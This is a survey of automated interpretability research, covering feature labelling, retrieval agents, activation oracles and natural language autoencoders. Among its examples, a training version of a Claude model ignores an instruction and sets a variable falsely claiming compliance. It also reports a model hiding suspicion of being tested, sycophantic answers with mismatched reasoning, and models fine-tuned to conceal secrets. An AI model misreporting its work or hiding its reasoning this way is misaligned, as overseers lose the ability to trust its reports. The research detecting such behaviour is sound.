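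*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active mainly in sentences about business competition. Amplifying it made the model write more about war. The feature seems to promote phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither the sentences that activate it nor the effect of amplifying it would reveal alone.

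VocabProj and TokenChange are two methods for labelling a feature by its effect. VocabProj multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its last activations into scores for possible next tokens. This single multiplication shows which tokens the feature directly promotes. TokenChange amplifies the feature while the model processes random texts, and records which tokens become more likely. A language model then turns either list of tokens into a label.

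To compare methods, the researchers separately amplified the labelled feature and two others, then asked an LLM judge which of the three resulting sets of texts fitted the label. For one set of features in Google's Gemma 2 model, the judge was right 49% of the time with the usual labels, which are based on the texts that most activate a feature. It was right 57% of the time with VocabProj labels and 55% with TokenChange labels, compared with 33% for guessing. The usual labels were better at predicting which texts activate a feature, and labels that drew on both kinds of evidence usually did best overall.

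Some features are much easier to describe by their effect on a model's output than by the text that activates them. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes a model write words about reputation but isn't active in any simple type of text. Features with low fuzzing scores had a slight tendency to get better labels when the researchers based the labels on interventions.

Other features may have no useful label of either kind. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) predicted which tokens each feature promotes from a model's weights alone, without using any text. In two Gemma 2 models, only about a quarter of the features had a coherent set of related tokens, though this share depends on thresholds that Liu and Deng chose after inspecting examples. They then removed features with coherent sets, one at a time, from Gemma and Llama models. In 88% to 100% of comparisons,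 this changed the predicted token's score more than removing another feature of similar strength did. This is good evidence for the predictions about features with coherent sets. Some of the other features may influence which earlier words the model attends to, which a list of tokens would not show.

### Agents that run their own experiments

A person who suspects that a feature responds to "stop" after "don't" would also test "stop" after "won't" and "please". A language model can do something similar when it runs as an agent, which means it chooses its own actions, receives the results and continues from there.

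An early example was MAIA, which Tamar Rott Shaham, Sarah Schwettmann and colleagues built for image-recognition networks. As Atkinson and Feucht describe it, MAIA used OpenAI's GPT-4V, which could retrieve the images that most activated a neuron, generate new images, edit existing ones and record the results. If a neuron responded to a dog on a beach, for example, MAIA could remove the dog and check whether the activation fell. To test MAIA, its developers made artificial neurons whose correct labels they knew. Human judges clearly preferred MAIA's labels to those of an earlier one-step method and slightly preferred them to labels written by people with the same tools.

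*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) applies this approach to language models. An agent writes pairs of closely matched texts, checks which ones activate a feature, and revises its label for the feature when a prediction fails. A few rounds were enough to improve on one-shot labels. But the method needs several language model calls per feature, later rounds do not always help, and the agent writes weaker tests for abstract features.

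It is also hard to tell whether an agent has made a discovery. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes an agent that studied groups of components whose roles researchers had already worked out. Its explanations seemed to agree well with the human ones, but this agreement hid problems with the evaluation. For instance, an agent might have read the published analysis during training. The paper proposes comparing components by what they do in the network, which doesn't require a human explanation to use as the correct answer.

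### An agent with a database instead of a trained interpreter

Sparse autoencoders need a great deal of training data before anyone can label their features. In *Retrieval is Enough*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) ask whether this training reveals anything that a search through the data could not. Their system, HARP, stores 26 million activations from one layer of Gemma 2, each with the text around the token that produced it. The texts come from about 3,900 documents.

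HARP's agent, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, receives an activation but not the text behind it. It searches the database for similar activations and reads their texts. If many are about music, it averages some of those activations to get a direction u for music. It then removes this direction from the original activation a:

$$\mathbf{a}' = \mathbf{a} - (\mathbf{a} \cdot \mathbf{u})\,\mathbf{u}$$

If a is (4, 3) and u is (1, 0), the remainder is (0, 3). The agent searches again with the remainder, which may lead to texts about record charts or artists, and repeats the process. It returns a list of concepts with their directions and a record of its searches, so a researcher can test each concept without trusting the agent.

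Balasubramanian and Feizi compared HARP with a sparse autoencoder and an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations:

| Task | HARP | Activation oracle | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a given concept (AUC) | 0.892 | 0.877 | 0.704 |
| The same, against closely related texts only | 0.856 | 0.756 | 0.693 |
| Identify a secret word | 73% | 80% | 51% |
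| Identify the user's assumed gender | 94% | 91% | 72% |

For the last two tasks, other researchers had trained versions of Gemma 2 to use a piece of information without stating it. HARP outperformed both rivals at revealing gender, but the activation oracle was better at revealing secret words. This contradicts the paper's abstract, according to which HARP outperforms both rivals at revealing such secrets. HARP still found the words with a single search of the database, so much of what the oracle does on this task may be recalling similar examples.

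HARP also did better than the other two systems at listing the main concepts in a passage. It did badly at first on passages about legislation because the database contained few legal texts, and the researchers fixed this by adding some. They consider this flexibility an advantage, since the other two systems would need retraining, but the added texts also gave HARP help on this test that the other systems did not have.

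The autoencoder's result in the first row is also evidence about labels. The test's ten concepts came from the labels of sparse features, and the autoencoder scored each text using the feature whose label defined the concept. Its AUC was still only 0.704, so the features often failed to detect what their labels described.

The results cover one family of models and only ten concepts in the detection test, so they don't show that training is unnecessary in general. HARP can find only concepts that correspond to simple directions, and it doesn't trace computations across several layers. Finding texts with similar activations shows what an activation has in common with others, but not how the network uses it.

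### Labelling the features of a chess network

Language models did poorly when Lin and colleagues had them label the features of Lc0's chess network. Stronger models may do better, since OpenAI found that more capable models wrote better labels for GPT-2's neurons. But a chess feature often depends on how several pieces relate to each other, which is harder to spot in a list of positions than a repeated word in a set of texts.

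Labels are easier to test in chess because a program can check a rule such as "a queen or rook could give checkmate on this square" exactly, without a language model having to guess which positions fit. Lin and colleagues' rule for such squares scored 75.2% and 64.5% on the two measures that Huang and colleagues used, while the GPT-2 labels averaged 64% and 50%. The comparison is rough because it sets one chess feature against 300 neurons in a different kind of network.

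HARP's method could also work with positions instead of texts. In the invented example of the bishop move to e4, an agent could search for positions where Lc0 has similar activations on h7. If the enemy king had just lost its last escape square in most of them, the agent could propose that as a label and build a direction for it. Researchers would then need to remove this direction from Lc0's activations and test whether the bishop move became less likely.

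## Language models that read activations and answer in words

An activation reader is a language model trained to take another network's activations as input and describe them in words. The activation oracle in HARP's comparison is an activation reader, and it needs neither labelled features nor a database. LLAMIA and QUEEN are activation readers for a chess engine. Most others read the activations of a language model nearly identical to themselves, which makes training easier but makes it harder to tell whether a description comes from the activations or is a guess.

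### Putting an activation into a prompt

LLAMIA needs a converter to turn Lc0's activations into input for a language model. An activation from another run of the same language model already has the right length, so a program can insert it directly where a token would go. The early methods Patchscopes and SelfIE did this without training and relied on the model to continue the text as if a word were there.

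In 2024, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced LatentQA, the task of answering questions about a model's activations, and trained a reader model to do it. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), each training example consists of activations, a question and an answer. A language model writes a control prompt, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate, and a question and answer about it. A program then records the activations of the target model, which the reader will learn to describe, as the target processes the prompt. Nobody has to interpret the activations to create the example, because the control prompt determines the answer.

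A model that reads activations is trained like a commentary model, but it receives a question and activations instead of a position and a move, and predicts the words of the answer. It learns to state a fact about the prompt rather than match an annotator's opinion. But if a sensible guess is usually right, training also rewards guessing.

### Activation Oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, tried to train a reader that could answer questions very different from those in its training data. Its prompt contains the number of the layer the activations came from, a row of placeholder tokens and a question. After the reader's second layer, a program adds one activation at each placeholder:

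$$\mathbf{r}_i^{\text{new}} = \mathbf{r}_i + \frac{\|\mathbf{r}_i\|}{\|\mathbf{v}_i\|}\,\mathbf{v}_i$$

Here r_i is the reader's own list of numbers at placeholder i, v_i is the activation to be inserted, and double bars denote a vector's length. If r_i is (3, 4), which has length 5, and v_i is (0, 20), the program shrinks v_i to (0, 5) and adds it to r_i to get (3, 9). This scaling keeps activations from any layer at a size the reader can process.

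The researchers trained their oracles on about a million examples. Some were LatentQA's questions about control prompts, and others were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review is positive. In about 60% of the examples, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens just before or after the ones that produced the activations. This task needs only ordinary text, so researchers can generate as many examples as they like.

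The main tests used models that other researchers had fine-tuned (trained further on a narrow set of examples) to keep a secret, like those in HARP's comparison. In the Taboo test, each of 20 models gives hints about a different secret word but never says it. The oracle, trained only on the original model's activations, named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On a test where the secret was an encoded instruction, it scored 59%, compared with 52%.

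The choice of activations affects these scores. The 21% came from using activations for the whole prompt, and Karvonen and colleagues found that a single token's activation could work better. The oracle in HARP's comparison identified far more of the secret words. Simple methods can also get secrets out of a model without looking inside it, such as having it continue a user message that starts with "The secret is". On one of the three kinds of secret, such methods did better than the oracle.

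In another test, the oracle had to find facts the target model had learned. The researchers fine-tuned models on biographies of 100 invented people, gave them a prompt containing only a name, and asked the oracle about that person's favourite food, sport and so on. Oracles for three open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% without oracle training, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. Since the prompt did not contain these facts, the oracles must have read some of them from the activations. The low scores may partly reflect weaknesses in the target models, which answered over 80% of open questions about the people correctly but were near chance on yes-or-no versions.

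Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their oracles often give wrong answers and don't indicate when an answer is uncertain. An oracle also doesn't show which part of an activation led to its answer.

### Rebuilding an activation from its description

A reader trained on questions can learn only from cases where researchers already know the answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, remove this requirement by training two models together. The verbalizer turns an activation h into a text of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor receives only this text and produces an estimate ĥ of the activation. Both aim to reduce the reconstruction error:

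$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{h} - \hat{\mathbf{h}}\|^2, \qquad \text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{L}{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{h} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}\|^2}$$

Here 𝔼 means the average over many activations, and h̄ is the average activation. FVE, the fraction of variance explained, is the same kind of score as the r² of AlphaZero's probes, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. If the reconstruction error is 0.15 and the average squared distance from h̄ is 0.5, the FVE is 0.7. The autoencoders in the study reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

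The reconstructor trains by comparing its estimate with the real activation. The verbalizer trains by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for texts that lead to smaller reconstruction errors. The training requires no human-written explanations, because the activation is the correct answer. A text that helps the reconstructor must contain information about the activation, whether or not a person would have written that text.

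The verbalizer's readable English comes from its initial training, not from this reward. Both models start as copies of the target model, and an untrained verbalizer produced nonsense. The researchers therefore first trained it on texts by Claude Opus 4.5, which had read the original passage and described what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at that point. Opus had not seen the activations, so its texts are guesses, much like the answers of a human simulator. Training on them gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it further. The verbalizer kept the style of these texts, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that the texts introduce "unknown biases" that the team didn't study carefully.

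The best evidence that the verbalizer's descriptions are accurate comes from cases that other methods confirmed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, and before the prompt mentioned vodka. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples whose prompts had been translated into English while the responses were left in the original language.

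The researchers also tested a description by editing it. While Opus 4.6 was writing a rhyming couplet, the verbalizer's text suggested that the model planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit references to mouse ones, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations. When they scaled the difference up enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often chose "mouse" or "house". The method worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd. When it works, it shows that part of the description corresponds to something that affects the model's output.

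In safety tests, the verbalizer's texts sometimes suggested that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested when its written answer didn't mention this. This happened in more than 5% of the transcripts for 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those evaluations the model never voiced the suspicion. Pushing its activations towards or away from a representation of being tested changed the measured rate in the expected direction. That supports using the measure to compare evaluations, but nobody can directly check what the model believed.

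### How a good reconstruction can mislead

The two models might develop a private code in which ordinary words have hidden meanings. In early experiments without the starting texts, some runs produced garbled text while the reconstruction score rose. The researchers checked the finished verbalizers by paraphrasing their texts, shuffling their points or translating them into French. These changes should disrupt a private code and lower the scores, but the scores fell only slightly.

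False details are a more common problem, because a description can get them wrong and still lead to almost the right activation. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, 8 for "Korean royal history" and 1 for a particular king, and the average activation is (0, 0). A description that gives the right subject but the wrong king might lead to (8, −1). The squared error is 4, and the squared distance from the average is 65, so the FVE is 1 − 4/65, or about 0.94. Correcting the king would raise the score by only 0.06.

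Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw errors of this kind. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer produced a false claim that the passage mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, which is a real source. False claims were common, and their rate stayed about the same throughout training. Removing true claims from the verbalizer's text hurt reconstruction more than removing false ones, but only on average, so this is a weak way to check a single claim. Claims were more reliable when they described general themes rather than specific details, and when they recurred at neighbouring tokens.

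These checks cover claims about the input, which anyone can compare with the passage. The verbalizer might be more or less accurate about what the target model is doing than about the input. Because it is itself a capable language model, it could draw a conclusion that the target model never drew. Even a true description may mention something the activation contains but the target model doesn't use.

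### Differences between activations

In October 2026, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues tested whether these autoencoders can also describe the difference between two activations (*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*). They began with word analogies. For example, Athens is to Greece as Oslo is to Norway, so they added the activations for "Greece" and "Oslo", subtracted the one for "Athens", and gave the result to the verbalizer. When the activations came from the words themselves, 80% to 87% of the texts across four models contained the fourth word of the analogy, here "Norway". The subtracted word almost never appeared. The fourth word still appeared in 77% to 82% of the texts for analogies where the third word's activation alone never produced it, so the verbalizer wasn't simply associating Oslo with Norway.

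The researchers then subtracted the original model's activations from those of a fine-tuned version on the same prompt. For most of the Taboo models, the verbalizer's description of the difference included the secret word. The most informative tokens came before the user's message, so the verbalizer couldn't have found the secret in that message. Training the verbalizer further on activation differences improved its results on models left out of that training. On models fine-tuned to give harmful advice, the method did better than one that only questions the model, but worse than the best methods for comparing models.

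An oracle may also base its answer on any part of an activation, with no record of which part it used. Predictive Concept Decoders, which Vincent Huang, Dami Choi and colleagues introduced in December 2025, address this weakness. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the decoders first reduce the activation to a small set of learned concepts, and a language model must answer from those. Researchers then have fewer possible causes to check, but they still have to work out what each concept means, which raises the same problems as labelling a sparse autoencoder's features.

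### Separating reading from guessing

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) examines whether verbal descriptions of activations contain more than the input text already reveals. The researchers repeated a common test in which a reader model receives activations from a text about, say, the United States and must name the country's currency. A Llama reader trained on LatentQA was right 64% of the time on average. The same model without that training also scored 64% when given the text instead of the activations. With a Ministral model, accuracy was 68% from the text and 61% from the activations.

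Even a reader that uses the activations may do little more than recover the input text. Li and colleagues trained a separate model to reconstruct the input from the activations, then had a language model answer from the reconstruction. This method matched the LatentQA reader on most of the tasks.

They also created the test with invented people that Karvonen and colleagues later adapted. The target model learned facts about each person that the reader had never seen. These are the results for country of origin:

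| Facts the target model learned | Text only | LatentQA reader |
|---|---|---|
| Typical for someone with that name | 36% | 72% |
| The same facts, shuffled among the people | 2% | 3% |
| Invented names and countries | 0% | 0% |

The reader did well only when the name suggested the answer. Part of its lead in the first row may come from its shorter answers, since scoring covered only the first 20 tokens. With more varied training, Karvonen and colleagues' oracles extracted some shuffled facts, so the failure isn't inherent to the approach. But the 72% shows how much of what looks like reading activations can be guessing.

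In March 2026, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Karvonen and colleagues' published oracles on more realistic problems (*Current activation oracles are hard to use*). Most of their experiments used Qwen3 32B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. When they asked the oracle what the model was uncertain about or considering, 49.4% of its answers were too vague to be useful, such as "The model is uncertain about its calculations". Others were specific but wrong. For example, while the model was working on a problem about arranging plates, the oracle answered that the model was considering arrangements of the letters in "BANANA".

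Jakkli and colleagues designed three tests that the oracle could not pass by recovering nearby words. In one, it had to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the model wrote it. The oracle kept giving "10" and "12", whether the answer was 138 or −8369.

In the second test, the model sometimes changed its answer to agree with the user but gave a different reason in its written reasoning. The oracle distinguished these cases from honest ones with an AUC of at most 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. A probe on the same activations reached 0.77, but the researchers tested it on its own training data, so its performance on new data would probably be lower.

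The third test used puzzles that each had a complete version and a version with a key fact missing. The researchers inserted the same neutral phrase into the model's reasoning on both versions and gave the oracle the activations for that phrase. In 53 of 54 cases, the oracle gave the same answer about whether information was missing, and it identified the missing fact at most once. Those activations might not have contained information about the missing fact, which a probe could have helped check.

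The oracle did somewhat better at explaining why the model was about to reconsider a step. About 10% of its answers were correct and specific, and about 5% remained after the researchers removed cases where a language model could find the reason from the preceding text. They then changed the earlier reasoning in 15 examples to give the model a new reason to reconsider. The oracle's answer changed correctly in eight of them, but in all eight it repeated a word from the text just before the activations it received.

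The oracle also had some successes. A push towards a "pirate" concept, too slight to noticeably change the model's own writing, made the oracle mention the sea. The oracle chose the right reason for reconsidering from four options 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a model given only the words, but there were only 15 questions, so the difference is about three answers. Sensitivity to small pushes may help explain the oracle's earlier success with fine-tuned models. Jakkli and colleagues cite research suggesting that narrow fine-tuning adds a similar constant shift to a model's activations, which ordinary training might not do.

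The clearest example of guessing involved topics that the Chinese government censors. When prompted to say whether a Qwen model was hiding information, the oracle detected censorship in five of nine answers with the model's activations and in seven of nine without them. The oracle is a fine-tuned Qwen model, so it already contained the censored facts. A later version of the study, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends that evaluations routinely include a run without activations.

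Together, these studies suggest six comparisons:

| Comparison | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Give a language model the input text instead of the activations | Whether the text already contains the answer |
| Reconstruct the text from the activations and answer from that | Whether recovering the text is enough |
| Give the reader the question without activations | Whether it can guess from its own knowledge or the question |
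| Keep the same tokens but change what came before them | Whether it relies on nearby words |
| Ask about facts that only the target model has learned | Whether it can report something it didn't already know |
| Train a probe on the same activations | Whether the information is there to read |

A description that fails the text comparison may still be true of the target model, but it isn't evidence that the reader got any information from the activations.

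### What better training improved

In June 2026, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues responded with a new training method in *Building Better Activation Oracles*. They argue that LatentQA encourages vague answers because its questions are about prompt details that the activations may not contain. In their method, Claude Sonnet 4.6 splits a model's written reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part. The question should be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but the activations at that point should plausibly contain the answer. The researchers also trained on text written by the target model, gave the oracle activations from five neighbouring layers and doubled the strength of the inserted activations.

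The original method scored 0.244 on AObench, the researchers' own set of tests, where guessing scores about 0. Replacing only the LatentQA questions raised the score to 0.310, and making all four changes raised it to 0.435. The score for specific answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205. The score for avoiding false claims fell at first, probably because the new questions encouraged more specific answers, then rose from 68.8% to 84.6% as the researchers added the other changes.

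They also found ways to get better results from existing oracles. The original oracle explained the model's changes of mind much better when given activations from the last 50 tokens than from only the last one, scoring 2.10 out of 5 instead of 1.26. The higher score also beat the target model's own score when it was asked the same question with the full text. Repeated sampling helps identify which answers are reliable. On the Taboo test, the oracle was right 46.6% of the time overall, but 94.3% of the time when at least eight of ten answers agreed. Only 19.4% of cases met that condition.

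Bauer and colleagues are less convincing when they attribute the near-chance result on detecting agreement with the user to how Jakkli and colleagues scored the test. In Bauer and colleagues' version, the original oracle usually answered "no", so its accuracy was 0.50 although its AUC was 0.83. But Jakkli and colleagues reported AUCs, and these were only 0.55 to 0.60. Differences in the models and examples may explain the gap better.

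Bauer and colleagues call the gains in capability "marginal" and those in ease of use substantial. The improved oracles still make many false claims. Training them on specific tasks often made them perform as well as linear probes, but never significantly better. In an early experiment, a model that received the same training, but with all the preceding text instead of activations, performed about as well as the oracle. The team doesn't consider this strong evidence, but it is the most important comparison for anyone who could read the text.

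### Models that explain themselves

An activation oracle usually starts as a copy of its target, so it comes close to explaining itself. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), by Belinda Li and colleagues, trains models to describe their own features and to predict what happens when researchers replace some of their activations. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the paper's main finding is that a model explains its own computations better than other models do.

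Predicting the result of an intervention provides a better training signal than imitating an annotator. Running the experiment gives the correct answer, so a convincing but wrong guess gets no credit. Descriptions of features are a weaker signal because they may have the same faults as other automatic labels. An explainer does better when it is a copy of the model it explains, but this doesn't prove that a model can observe its own reasoning. The copy may do better simply because its layers already encode information in the same way.

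*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes making explanation a conversation. In "agentic interpretability", a model keeps track of what the user understands and actively helps the user understand the model. In one hypothetical example, a version of AlphaZero that can talk finds out that a player understands sacrifices but not complex positional play. It introduces a new concept under the made-up name "super_chess_37" and designs puzzles to teach the concept step by step.

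Kim, Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge several trade-offs. A conversation may be an inefficient way to get a complete explanation and could miss important behaviour. The method is hard to evaluate because the user's replies are part of it and no two conversations are the same. Researchers also can't easily improve it without involving people, although language models can sometimes stand in for them. The model's picture of the user might affect its behaviour in unwanted ways. Most importantly, the method depends on a cooperative model, so they consider methods that inspect the network better suited to detecting deception.

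The assumption that a model will cooperate is a strong one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a training version of Claude Mythos Preview that used a macro despite an instruction not to, and added a variable called "No_macro_used" set to true. Such a model might have repeated the false claim in conversation. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues suggest questioning a model while changing its activations, which could reveal contradictions, but they present this as an untested idea.

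### What changes with a game network

Most activation readers work better when they are closely related to the models they read. Li and colleagues trained a Ministral model to read Llama's activations, and its accuracy on six tasks was 0% to 20%, compared with 41% to 84% for a Llama reader. Ministral and Llama are about the same size, and both work with English text.

Lc0 is much further from any language model. It processes squares instead of words and was not trained on text, so a reader can't start as a copy of it, and training has to build the whole connection between its activations and words. QUEEN's training did this for questions about the board, using correct answers supplied by a program, but no program can supply the correct reason for Lc0's preference for a move. Training on the results of interventions, as Belinda Li and colleagues do, could partly fill this gap. Researchers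 could replace Lc0's activations for a square, record how the probability of that move changes, and train the reader to predict the change.

An autoencoder for Lc0 would need no correct explanations, but its verbalizer could earn a high reward by copying the board and explaining nothing if the reconstructor learned to work out Lc0's activations from a list of the pieces and their squares. Such a list takes fewer than 100 characters. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoid complete copying because the passages they use are longer than the verbalizer's texts. Researchers could instead compare two versions of Lc0 on the same position, following Blasi Núñez and colleagues. A list of pieces could not describe the difference between the two sets of activations, because the board is the same for both.

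The starting texts would also be a problem. They would probably come from chess commentary or from a language model trained on it, so the verbalizer would begin as a human simulator. Reinforcement learning could change this, but a penalty for departing too far from readable language would limit how much.

Lc0 may also represent some concepts that have no name. A verbalizer could describe a familiar concept in one word, but might need many example positions to convey an unfamiliar one. A made-up word like "super_chess_37" would make such a concept easier to refer to, but players would still have to learn its meaning from positions, as the grandmasters did with AlphaZero's puzzles.
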